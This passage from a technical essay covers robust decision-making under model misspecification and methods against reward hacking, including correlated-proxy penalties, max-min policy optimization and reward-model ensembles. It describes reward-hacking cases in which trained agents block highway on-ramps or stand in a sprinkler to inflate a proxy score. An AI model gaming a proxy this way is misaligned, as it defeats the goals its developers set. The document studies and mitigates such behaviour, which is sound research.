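In the second form, the decision-maker applies the multiplier criterion to each structured model and takes the lowest result. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a protective belt around the structured ones. When $\lambda$ is infinite, the unstructured models are excluded and the criterion becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

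In this example, the risky option again pays 10 or nothing, and the safe option always pays 8.5. The risky option has a 10% chance of failure under one structured model and a 12% chance under the other. The table gives its value under each model after the adjustment. The criterion uses the lower of the two.

| λ | Value, 10% model | Value, 12% model | Worst-case chance of failure | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
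| Infinite (no belt) | 9.00 | 8.80 | 12% | Risky |
| 50 | 8.91 | 8.69 | 14% | Risky |
| 15 | 8.64 | 8.38 | 21% | Safe |
| 10 | 8.41 | 8.13 | 27% | Safe |

Without the belt, the risky option is worth at least 8.8, so max-min chooses it. With the belt, the decision-maker switches to the safe option once $\lambda$ falls to about 20, even though the risky option has the higher expected payoff under both structured models. This can be sensible if the true chance of failure might be 20%, a probability outside both models.

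Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this kind of disagreement to define neutrality to misspecification. A decision-maker is neutral if, whenever every structured model ranks one option at least as high as another, the decision-maker does too. They prove that someone who follows their criterion is neutral exactly when the criterion reduces to plain max-min over the structured models. A decision-maker who uses max-min is therefore cautious about which model is right but unconcerned that all of them may be wrong.

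The same result applies to sets of priors. Whatever weights a Bayesian puts on the two models, the predicted chance of failure lies between 10% and 12%. Taking the worst case over every possible prior gives 8.8, the same as max-min over the two models. In an earlier version of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021) offer a robust Bayesian reading in which the structured set consists of such weighted mixtures and the belt surrounds them.

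The minimum over structured models comes from an axiom they call caution. It requires the decision-maker to take a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is better under every structured model, after the allowance for misspecification. A less cautious person could accept the belt and reject this axiom. Hansen and Sargent's 2005 framework has separate parameters for doubts about each model and doubts about the models' probabilities. If the two models are equally likely, and $\lambda=10$ for the first kind of doubt with none of the second kind, the risky option is worth the average of 8.41 and 8.13, or 8.27. If evidence then cuts the probability of the 12% model to 1%, the value rises to 8.41, but the minimum stays at 8.13 until the decision-maker removes that model from the set. Averaging also has a weakness, as Hansen and Sargent acknowledge, because the probabilities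 come from applying Bayes' rule to models that the decision-maker distrusts.

Adding a structured model can only lower the value of a decision if $\lambda$ stays the same. At $\lambda=15$, a decision-maker with only the 10% model values the risky option at 8.64 and takes it, and adding the 12% model lowers the value to 8.38. But a richer set of models may reduce the decision-maker's fear that all of them are wrong. If the decision-maker therefore raises $\lambda$ to 50, the value rises to 8.69. The 2021 version acknowledges that the effect can go either way. The axioms do not determine the size of $\lambda$, so the decision-maker has to choose it.

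Like KL balls, the belt protects against wrong probabilities only for outcomes to which at least one structured model gives positive probability. The adversary cannot use any other outcome. For the belt, this limit follows from another axiom, which requires indifference between two options that are certain to give the same outcome under every structured model.

### A KL ball around the posterior

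A Bayesian analysis usually ends once the analyst has built the best model that time and computing power allow and calculated a posterior. Watson and Holmes go on to ask whether the decision would still be sound if the model were wrong. How much an error matters depends on the decision. For example, if the data follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the analyst fits a normal distribution, the estimated mean will still be right. But the normal model puts the chance of a value above 4 at 0.13%, when the true chance is 1.8%.

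Their method takes the worst expected loss over all distributions in a KL ball of radius $C$ around the posterior. The worst case is again a tilted distribution, the posterior with more weight on high losses. Because the adversary changes the posterior directly, the ball, unlike the older sets of priors, can cover errors in the noise model as well as in the prior.

In a fictitious vaccination example, the status quo has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination but a greater spread of losses. A very small radius is enough to make vaccination the better choice in the worst case. Watson and Holmes also tried a gentler test, in which they randomly reweighted the posterior samples many times and counted how often each option was the better choice. Vaccination was never the better choice more than half the time, even under large perturbations.

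They also compared schedules for breast cancer screening, using posterior samples from an earlier study. Under the model, the best schedule was a first screen at age 59 and another every 15 months. Shifting 2%, 5% or 10% of the probability towards high losses corresponded to KL radii of roughly 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3. Even at small radii, starting at 55 was better in the worst case, because a small group of women who develop the disease accounts for most of the expected loss.

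Watson and Holmes justify KL with a coherence theorem. If an analyst processes the data in two batches and finds the worst-case distribution after each one, only KL guarantees the same answer as processing all the data at once. They consider the choice of radius an open problem. One of their suggestions is to stop increasing the radius when 99% of the probability falls on 1% of the posterior samples. This requires a KL divergence of at least 4.5, which is fifteen times the largest radius in the screening example.

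Robert and Rousseau doubt that KL is a suitable measure. Their most serious objection is that the posterior for an unknown quantity narrows as data accumulate, and a KL ball of fixed radius narrows with it. Suppose the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000. A radius of 0.3 then lowers the estimate by 0.077 in the first case and by 0.0077 in the second. If a wrong model puts the estimate 0.5 too high, the radius needed to cover the error is 12.5 after 100 observations and 1,250 after 10,000. With a fixed radius, the analysis would look more robust with every new observation while the error stayed the same. The earlier ball around the distribution of scores does not have this problem, because individual scores remain spread out however many there are.

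Robert and Rousseau add that a KL radius is too abstract to choose by intuition, and they suggest limiting a quantity the analyst understands instead. They also object that each option gets its own worst-case distribution, whereas Bayesians usually form beliefs before choosing, and they see no reason to require such distributions to be coherent. This second objection applies to any worst-case method in which the adversary picks a distribution after seeing the decision. A decision-maker who uses the adversary to test options, not to form beliefs, can accept this, so the objection is easier to dismiss than the problem of the narrowing ball.

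### Why a wrong model stretches the set

A Bayesian ambiguity set avoids the narrowing by instead surrounding the predictive distribution, which is the distribution the posterior implies for the next observation. The predictive distribution's spread does not vanish as data accumulate. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, examine two such sets from their earlier work. One limits the KL divergence from the predictive distribution, and the other limits the average KL divergence from the individual models, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

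Both sets inherit the posterior's mistakes. *Principles of Bayesian Inference Using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) explains that when every model is wrong, Bayesian inference estimates the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, which gives great weight to the tails. Suppose 80% of observations lie around 0 and 20% around 10, and the analyst fits a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The posterior concentrates around a mean of 2, where there are few observations, because a model centered on 0 would make the values near 10 almost impossible.

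An ambiguity set centred on the wrong distribution needs a larger radius to include the true one. The larger set also includes many distributions that are no more plausible and may be much worse for the decision.

Dellaporta and colleagues illustrate this with a normal model and training data that contain 20% outliers. They compare the true distribution with a pathological one whose mean is too high. The average KL divergence is 0.17 for the pathological distribution and 0.42 for the true one. The corresponding values are 0.18 and 0.38 when measured from the predictive distribution. Under either measure, any radius large enough to include the true distribution also includes the pathological one.

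Their remedy, DRO-RoBAS (distributionally robust optimization with robust Bayesian ambiguity sets), changes both the centre and the distance. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a kernel $k(x,y)$ to measure how similar two outcomes are. A Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical outcomes and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $R$, then

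$$D^2(P,R)=E[k(X,X')]-2E[k(X,Y)]+E[k(Y,Y')]$$

Outliers have a limited effect on this distance. Moving 20% of the probability from 0 to 10 produces a distance of 0.28, and so does moving it from 0 to 1,000, although the mean shifts by 2 in the first case and 200 in the second.

To find the centre, the method puts a prior on the data distribution instead of on the model's parameters. It reweights the observations at random, finds the model closest to the reweighted data in kernel distance, and repeats this many times. The average of the resulting models is the new centre. No step assumes that one of the models is true. In the example with outliers, the true distribution is now at a distance of 0.55 and the pathological one at 0.65, so a radius between the two includes the true distribution and excludes the pathological one.

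The set excludes one bad distribution but still contains other severe ones. With a Gaussian kernel, a radius of 0.55 lets the adversary move about 39% of the probability to any outcome, however bad. The worst case is therefore useful only if the analyst limits how bad the outcomes can be.

### The newsvendor and portfolio tests

Dellaporta and colleagues tested DRO-RoBAS on a newsvendor who pays 8 for each unit of unmet demand and 3 for each unsold unit. They ran each experiment 100 times with 20 observations of past demand. In one experiment, true demand had two peaks but the model allowed only one. The older Bayesian sets were centered between the peaks, needed very large radii to include the true distribution, and led to costly orders. DRO-RoBAS did better because its random reweighting sometimes favored one peak and sometimes the other.

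A kernel ball around the raw data, with no model, was competitive with DRO-RoBAS. With a single product, its average cost was lower at most radii below 1, by no more than 1 unit, but its costs varied more. With five products, its costs were slightly lower on average and slightly less variable. A decision-maker who can do without a model may therefore gain little from using a robust one.

The second experiment added outliers to the training data but not the test data. With no outliers, both older KL sets beat DRO-RoBAS. With 10% or 20% outliers, DRO-RoBAS gave the best balance between average cost and variability.

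A portfolio test used 100 observations of five assets, three of them with contaminated returns. The contamination harmed the performance of all the other methods tested but did not affect DRO-RoBAS. At 10% contamination, the ball centred on the raw data did worse than DRO-RoBAS at radii below 0.2 and about as well above that. Both methods use the kernel distance, so the advantage at small radii comes from the choice of centre, which helped more in this test than enlarging the ball.

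The method still needs a radius. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the set contains the truth if

$$\text{radius}\;\ge\;\min_{\theta}D(P_\theta,P^\ast)+C_n$$

where $P^\ast$ is the true distribution, $P_\theta$ is the model with parameter $\theta$, and $C_n$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The first term is the distance from the truth to the nearest model. Like the earlier allowance for bias, it does not shrink with more data, so the analyst has to estimate or assume it. Making the radius very large to be safe is a poor substitute. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if the set allows too many kinds of error, little of value may remain to be said about the decision.

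The tests with outliers also assume that the outliers are mistakes. They don't recur in the demand the newsvendor later faces, so the best policy is to ignore them. Someone optimizing a proxy may instead need to take outliers into account. In the earlier example of a thousand options, ten had a noise variance of 100 and the rest had a variance of 1. If the analyst could measure the noise directly, a robust fit would treat the ten as contamination, keep the estimated variance near 1 and forecast nearly 8 for the winner. An ordinary fit would let the ten raise the estimated variance to about 2, which would lower the forecast to about 5. The true value is 0.15, so both forecasts are much too high, but the robust one is further off because it largely disregards the noisy options, and the winner is one of them.

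## What does a worst case over every reward correlated with the proxy recommend?

The ambiguity sets described so far contain probability distributions. When the proxy is in doubt, a set can instead contain every target reward function that fits what the developer knows about the proxy. Two recent papers build such a set using only the correlation between proxy and target in ordinary behaviour.

### A proxy that works until someone optimizes it

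*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that people design a proxy with some usual range of behaviour in mind. One of its examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share a road with human drivers. The target is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a system trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps with automated cars. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, while the drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

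The definition starts from a reference policy, which here imitates typical human driving. The policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situation-action pairs it produces when run. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the target over this distribution is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

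This definition excludes proxies that were bad from the start, such as the target with its sign reversed. It also sets a threshold, so a smaller improvement than hoped does not count as hacking. Under an older definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the target up to scaling, which almost no real proxy is. Correlation is a much weaker requirement, since it allows the proxy and target to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely encounters.

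Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. Besides traffic, they used

- a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns
- an insulin-dosing simulator whose proxy counts the cost of treatment and whose target is the patient's health
- a grid world where a robot should water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered
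- a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the target.

In every environment, the proxy was positively correlated with the target under the reference policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint always produced a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

Their remedy is to maximize

$$\text{average proxy reward}\;-\;\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

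where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The penalty vanishes as the correlation approaches 1. The objective comes from a lower bound on the true gain over the reference policy. If $g$ is the gain in the proxy, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference policy, then

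$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

The usual penalty in language-model training measures how far the policy's choice of actions has moved from the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure the change in the whole occupancy measure, because small changes in action can add up. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In that environment, the true reward was −72,600 for the reference policy, −73,400 with the usual KL penalty and −47,600 with the new penalty. For a language model that answers single prompts, the two kinds of distance coincide, so only the switch from KL to chi-squared matters. That switch raised the true score from 16.81 to 16.94, with the reference at 16.37. All these results use the best penalty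 weight in each case, which the researchers found by looking at the true reward, something a developer could not do.

### Deriving the worst case

Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), optimizes one proxy with a penalty. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) pose the problem as distributionally robust optimization. They look for the policy that does best when the target is the worst reward whose correlation with the proxy is $r$.

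Write $X$ for the proxy and $R$ for a possible target, both in standard units, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Write $E_0$ for an average under that policy. The ambiguity set is

$$\left\{R:\;E_0[R]=0,\quad E_0[R^2]=1,\quad E_0[RX]=r\right\}$$

We can fix the mean and standard deviation of the target without loss of generality, because other values would shift and rescale every policy's score in the same way.

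The adversary minimizes the average of $R$ under the new policy, but the three constraints are averages under the reference policy. A change of measure lets us write the objective as an average under the reference policy too. Let $w$ be the frequency of a situation-action pair under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy. The average of $R$ under the new policy then equals the average of $wR$ under the reference policy. The proxy gain is $g=E_0[wX]$, and the divergence is $\chi^2=E_0[(w-1)^2]$.

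Now split $w$ into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder:

$$w=1+gX+u$$

The remainder $u$ has mean zero and no correlation with $X$, and its variance is $\chi^2-g^2$. Every reward in the set splits in a similar way, as

$$R=rX+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;W$$

where $W$ can be anything with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with $X$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging gives

$$E_0[wR]=r\,g+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;E_0[uW]$$

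The adversary controls only $W$. The last average is lowest when $W$ is exactly opposed to $u$, so the worst-case reward is

$$R^*=rX-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\frac{u}{\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}}$$

and the policy's worst-case gain is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

Liu and colleagues reach the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. They call the method that maximizes it max-min policy optimization.

The worst-case reward penalizes whatever the new policy does more often than the original policy did, for reasons unrelated to the proxy. Suppose length is unrelated to the proxy score among a language model's original answers, but training makes the answers longer. The worst-case reward then penalizes longer answers, because the assumed correlation with the proxy does not rule out a true reward that does so.

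The first term of the formula is shrinkage. When the prior and noise variances both equal 1, $r$ is 0.71, the same factor that the earlier normal model applied to the gain from picking the top score. The second term, which is new, allows for every way the target could depart from the shrunken prediction while keeping the same correlation, so it doesn't assume that errors are normal or equally large for all options.

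Liu and colleagues prove that a policy's true gain over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the target, is at least this worst case under two conditions. First, the target must belong to the set, which means that its correlation with the proxy is $r$. Second, the new policy must never do anything that the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't constrain the rewards for such behavior and the adversary could make them arbitrarily low. If the new policy raises the proxy, the guarantee still holds when the true correlation is above $r$, because the real worst case is then better than the calculated one, but a correlation below $r$ can break it.

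### Which policies pass

Suppose $r=0.6$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.8$. One policy raises the proxy by 1 standard deviation and has a divergence of 1.25. Its worst-case gain is

$$0.6\times1-0.8\sqrt{1.25-1}=0.6-0.4=+0.2$$

A second policy raises the proxy by 2 and has a divergence of 8:

$$0.6\times2-0.8\sqrt{8-4}=1.2-1.6=-0.4$$

The second policy ranks higher on the proxy and also under shrinkage, which predicts a true gain of 1.2 for it and 0.6 for the first. The first policy ranks higher on the worst case, where the second scores below 0, the score of the reference policy, and so is worse than doing nothing. If the correlation were really 0.4, the first policy's worst case would also drop below 0, from +0.2 to −0.06.

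The second policy does not fail simply because it moves too far. Suppose someone tosses a coin before each run to decide between following it and following the reference policy. The gain falls to 1 and the divergence to 2, and the worst case is −0.2, half of what it was. Mixing a policy with the reference shrinks its score towards zero but never changes the sign. The sign depends on how much of the change in behaviour follows the proxy. A policy that raises the proxy has a positive worst case exactly when

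$$\frac{g^2}{\chi^2}>1-r^2$$

With a correlation of 0.6 the threshold is 64%. The ratio is 80% for the first policy and 50% for the second.

ORPO's bound is positive under the same condition, so both methods can prove that the same policies beat the reference, but they rank policies differently. ORPO's bound is looser (0.18 for the first policy), and its objective applies a smaller penalty when the correlation is weak. At $r=0.3$, the max-min objective penalizes each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ as much as a loss of 3.2 units of proxy gain, while ORPO penalizes each unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ as much as a loss of 0.95 units.

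One kind of change escapes the penalty altogether. If the new policy reweights the reference policy's behaviour linearly in the proxy, so that $w=1+gX$, there is no remainder for the adversary to exploit. The divergence is exactly $g^2$ and the penalty is zero. The target's average then changes by

$$E_0[gX\cdot R]=g\,r$$

which is the same for every reward in the set. The policy's value depends on the target only through the correlation, and the correlation is the one thing the set fixes.

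Linear reweighting is limited because no outcome can have a negative probability. If the lowest score is two standard deviations below average, $g$ can be at most 0.5, for a guaranteed true gain of 0.3. Exceeding this limit requires favouring high scores more steeply, for example by drawing N responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. This brings the penalty back even when the policy depends only on the proxy. The table assumes normally distributed scores and $r=0.6$.

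| N | Proxy gain | Divergence | Worst-case true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.27 | −0.04 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | −0.57 |

The worst case rises and then falls, as accuracy did in the mathematics experiment with a learned reward. The set of correlated rewards includes targets that increase with the proxy over most of its range and drop at the top. A correlation measured on ordinary responses cannot rule these out, because very high scores are too rare to affect it much. The set therefore partly covers extremal divergence, as long as the reference policy sometimes produces the extreme cases.

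When scores are normally distributed and $r=0.6$, no policy has a worst case better than about 0.31. The policy that achieves this favours high scores but doesn't choose only the highest. It drops every response scoring more than about one standard deviation below average and weights the rest in proportion to how far they lie above that cut-off.

This helps in the earlier example of a thousand options, ten of which had a noise variance of 100. Max-min over a KL ball around the analyst's model still picked one of the ten. If the reference policy chooses an option at random, the correlation between score and value over all thousand options is 0.58. Picking the top-scoring option then has a divergence of 999 and a worst case of about −20, so max-min rejects it. Max-min instead drops options that score below about −1.6 and chooses among the rest with probabilities that rise linearly with the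 score. This policy guarantees 0.18, and the option it chooses is actually worth about 0.5 on average, compared with 0.15 for the top-scoring option. The analyst needs the right correlation but does not have to know which options are noisy, or that any are. The policy still gives up a lot of value, because the top-scoring option among the 990 outside the noisy ten is worth about 2.3.

### What happened in the five environments

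Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies in the same five environments, using only the proxy reward. Counting how often a policy encounters each situation is impossible in a simulator with continuous speeds or glucose levels. Both methods therefore train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and use its odds to estimate $w$.

The original ORPO code trained the discriminator very little. Its loss in the traffic environment stayed near 1.4, the value that pure guessing would produce. Liu and colleagues trained theirs until the loss fell below 0.2, and they added a second baseline that combines ORPO's objective with this fuller training. In the glucose environment, the change increased training time from 7 hours to about 37.

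The table gives true returns in each environment's own units. Worst-case returns are on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

| Environment | Return | Reference | ORPO | ORPO, fuller training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | True | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| | Worst case | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | True | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| | Worst case | 0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
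| Glucose | True | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,300 | −48,200 |
| | Worst case | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | True | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| | Worst case | 0 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
| Language model | True | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 |
| | Worst case | 0 | −1.84 | – | −0.10 |

Max-min has the best worst case in four environments, often by a huge margin. In the tomato world, ORPO with fuller training has a better worst case than max-min. However, max-min less often enters situations that the reference policy never visits, and the worst-case figures leave those situations out.

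The comparison favours max-min, because max-min was trained to maximize the worst-case return. The value of $r$ in each environment was also chosen to give max-min its best worst case, since the true correlation is assumed to be unknown. A better worst case shows that the optimization worked, but whether the policies are better depends on the true returns, which are mixed. Original ORPO has the higher true return in the traffic, tomato and language environments, and max-min has the higher one in pandemic and glucose. Original ORPO's pandemic policy is the only one in the table that did worse than the reference, so it is the only case of reward hacking as defined above.

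Every trained policy has a negative worst-case return, and none, including the max-min policies, was guaranteed to beat the reference policy, although all but one did. The true rewards evidently gave these policies much higher returns than the worst reward in the set would have. Proxy gains in traffic were only about 1 to 4 standard units, so a worst case of −19,600 comes almost entirely from the divergence term. A policy can have a worst case this low if it spends even a little time in situations that are extremely rare under the reference policy.

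The figures also depend on the discriminator. In the pandemic and glucose environments, longer training barely improved it, and Liu and colleagues stopped training early. They suspect it may miss rare events there. If it does, the real worst cases could be lower than those in the table.

Training the discriminator more fully accounts for part of the improvement. In the glucose environment, it raised ORPO's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8, and changing the objective raised it further to −1.7. In traffic, fuller training improved ORPO's worst case but lowered its true return from −666 to −799. A more accurate penalty makes the policy more cautious, which lowers the true return when the actual target is not the worst one.

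For the language model, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of five small reward models. This ensemble reached a true return of 16.12, barely above the reference policy's 15.97, and its worst case was lower than max-min's. The differences between methods are small, and the "true" return is itself the score of a larger reward model.

### When the target is a sum of known features

The set of all rewards correlated with the proxy includes many that nobody would hold. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version, linear max-min, in which the target must be a weighted sum of known features. In the traffic environment, these might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can choose only the weights, and the resulting reward must still have the same correlation with the proxy.

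This version assumes that the list of features is complete and that no feature has a negative weight, so the developer must know whether each one raises or lowers the reward. The reference policy's behaviour must also vary enough to separate the features, because the data cannot distinguish the weights of two features that always move together.

The general problem has no closed-form solution. Liu and colleagues get one for a modified problem, in which they transform the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy, and require the weights on the transformed features to be non-negative. This differs slightly from the original restriction because, when two features are positively correlated, a positive weight on one transformed feature alone amounts to a negative weight on one of the original features.

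A smaller set of rewards makes the worst case less severe, and a developer can see from the worst-case weights which feature a policy is most exposed to. The next table gives worst-case returns over weighted sums of the proxy's features, then over weighted sums of the target's features. The target replaces speed with commute time in traffic and adds political cost in the pandemic simulator.

| Environment | Features | ORPO | ORPO, fuller training | Max-min | Linear max-min |
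|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Proxy's | −0.69 | −0.44 | −0.06 | +0.20 |
| | Target's | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic | Proxy's | −2.41 | −1.36 | −1.11 | +0.65 |
| | Target's | −2.65 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.17 |

With the proxy's features, linear max-min is the only method with a positive worst case, so under its assumptions it is guaranteed to beat the reference policy. It also did well on the actual target, with a return of −675 in traffic, close to ORPO's, and −9.9 in the pandemic simulator, the best of any method.

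The linear version loses its guarantee when the target uses features that were missing in training. Its worst case falls from +0.20 to −0.12 in traffic and from +0.65 to −0.17 in the pandemic simulator. The worst case for plain max-min, which assumed nothing about features, stays the same to two decimal places. In the pandemic simulator, it stays the same because the plain max-min policy never incurs political cost. The linear version's policy does, and the worst-case reward puts its largest weight on that feature.

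Liu and colleagues also compared each policy's average return over 1,000 sets of weights for the target's features, drawn at each of several correlation levels. Plain max-min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. Linear max-min did best at particular levels, around 0.3 in traffic and between 0.7 and 0.9 in the pandemic simulator. The linear max-min policy therefore often performed well even with an incomplete list of features, but it no longer had a guarantee.

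## What do ensembles of reward models assume about the worst case?

A developer who distrusts one reward model can train several and compare their scores. The ensemble is a small ambiguity set because it contains only a few learned guesses at the target, rather than every reward that fits a measured correlation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the members' scores into one reward:

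- the mean of the scores
- the minimum, which takes the lowest score any member gives the response
- the mean minus a constant times the variance of the scores.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters to measure the target, and trained five much smaller models on its preferences, differing only in their random seeds. When the policy returned the best of up to 12,500 responses, taking the minimum of the five scores or penalizing their variance led to no over-optimization, even after they mislabelled a quarter of the preferences. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimization with the mislabelled data. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

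Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human annotations in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but reward models with different pretraining often gave their top scores to different responses from the same set of 16. Ensembles with varied pretraining did best. On one summarization task, summaries selected by the mean score of such an ensemble beat the original policy's 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The mean was usually among the best rules for combining scores, and the minimum generally did worse.

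Researchers still disagree about whether the minimum score works better than the mean. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports better results with the minimum. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), which uses one model to predict both a score and its uncertainty, also reports better results from cautious scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found almost no difference. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum and a disagreement penalty each did so for 10.8%, or one more problem. A perfect selector would have reached 37%.

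### What the minimum takes for granted

Taking the minimum makes sense only if the members' scores share a zero point, but preference data determine only the differences between scores. Suppose one member scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 0 and 2. The minimum is higher for the second response, at 2 against 0. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its preferences, but the minimum is then higher for the first response, at 5 against 4. The mean is higher for the second response in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

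The minimum also lets the adversary switch members from one response to the next. Suppose one member scores response A at 4 and response B at 0, another scores A at 0 and B at 4, and a policy gives each response half the time. The policy averages 2 under either member, so its worst case over the two reward functions is 2. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0 for both, so the policy averages 0. The per-response minimum is stricter than the max-min method for correlated rewards, in which the adversary must choose one reward function for the whole policy.

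### An adversary who reweights the members

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward $r$ of a response as uncertain, with distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each member's score equal probability. An adversary may tilt $p$ towards low scores at a price $\lambda$ per unit of KL divergence. This is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, applied to the scores of a single response, so the KL dual gives

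$$\text{effective reward}=-\lambda\log E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from tilting much, and the effective reward approaches the mean. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the penalty is negligible, and the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With $k$ members, the effective reward is never below the minimum and never more than $\lambda\log k$ above it, so it converges to the minimum as $\lambda$ falls. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu-\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, as it did for normal payoffs earlier, which is the variance penalty with a constant of $1/(2\lambda)$.

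An ensemble's scores need not be normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten members score a response 3 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| λ | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact effective reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 20% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 27% | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | nearly 100% | −0.60 | −2.92 |

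At $\lambda=1$ the variance rule is not cautious enough, because it ignores the fact that the low scores lie much further from the mean than the high ones. At 0.25 it gives −2.92, almost two points below the lowest score from any member. No reweighting of the ten scores could produce that value. The rule assumes a normal distribution, which has no lower limit, so its adversary can use scores that no member gave. (The variance here divides by ten, following Coste and colleagues. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine, which gives 0.78 and −3.49.)

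Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate the distribution's shape beyond its variance from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members.

They also suggest setting $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference. This saves the developer from tuning a second weight, though they acknowledge that the two serve different purposes. The resulting penalty can be severe. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the constant in the variance rule would be 50, compared with the 0.1 and 0.5 for which they report results. The exact formula for five members would then stay within 0.02 of the minimum.

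### Why a Bayesian reading gives a bonus

The same set-up can also reward uncertainty. One Bayesian account of training with a KL penalty treats the reference policy as a prior over responses. It assumes that a response with reward $r$ "succeeds" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. The trained policy is then the posterior distribution over responses, given success. If the reward is uncertain, Bayes' rule averages the probability of success over $p$, and the effective reward becomes

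$$\beta\log E_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The exponential curve bends upwards, so a score above the mean raises this average more than a score equally far below the mean lowers it. For a normal distribution the result is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which adds the term that the penalty subtracts. With $\beta=1$, the response that divided the ten members scores 2.78 instead of 0.54. It would rank above a response that all ten members score 2.5, but below it under the mean or the penalty.

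This bonus comes more from the assumption about success than from Bayesian reasoning in general. A Bayesian who maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty averages $r$ and uses the mean without adjusting it up or down. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ instead makes a small chance of an excellent response very valuable. Hahami and colleagues call the bonus optimal under the assumption about success when robustness is not a concern. But robustness matters here because the highest-scoring responses are often the ones the reward model has misjudged.

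### When every member is wrong

Now suppose all ten members give a response a score of 3, but its true value is −1. The effective reward is 3 at every $\lambda$, because reweighting identical scores doesn't change their average. The mean and the minimum are also 3, and the variance penalty is zero.

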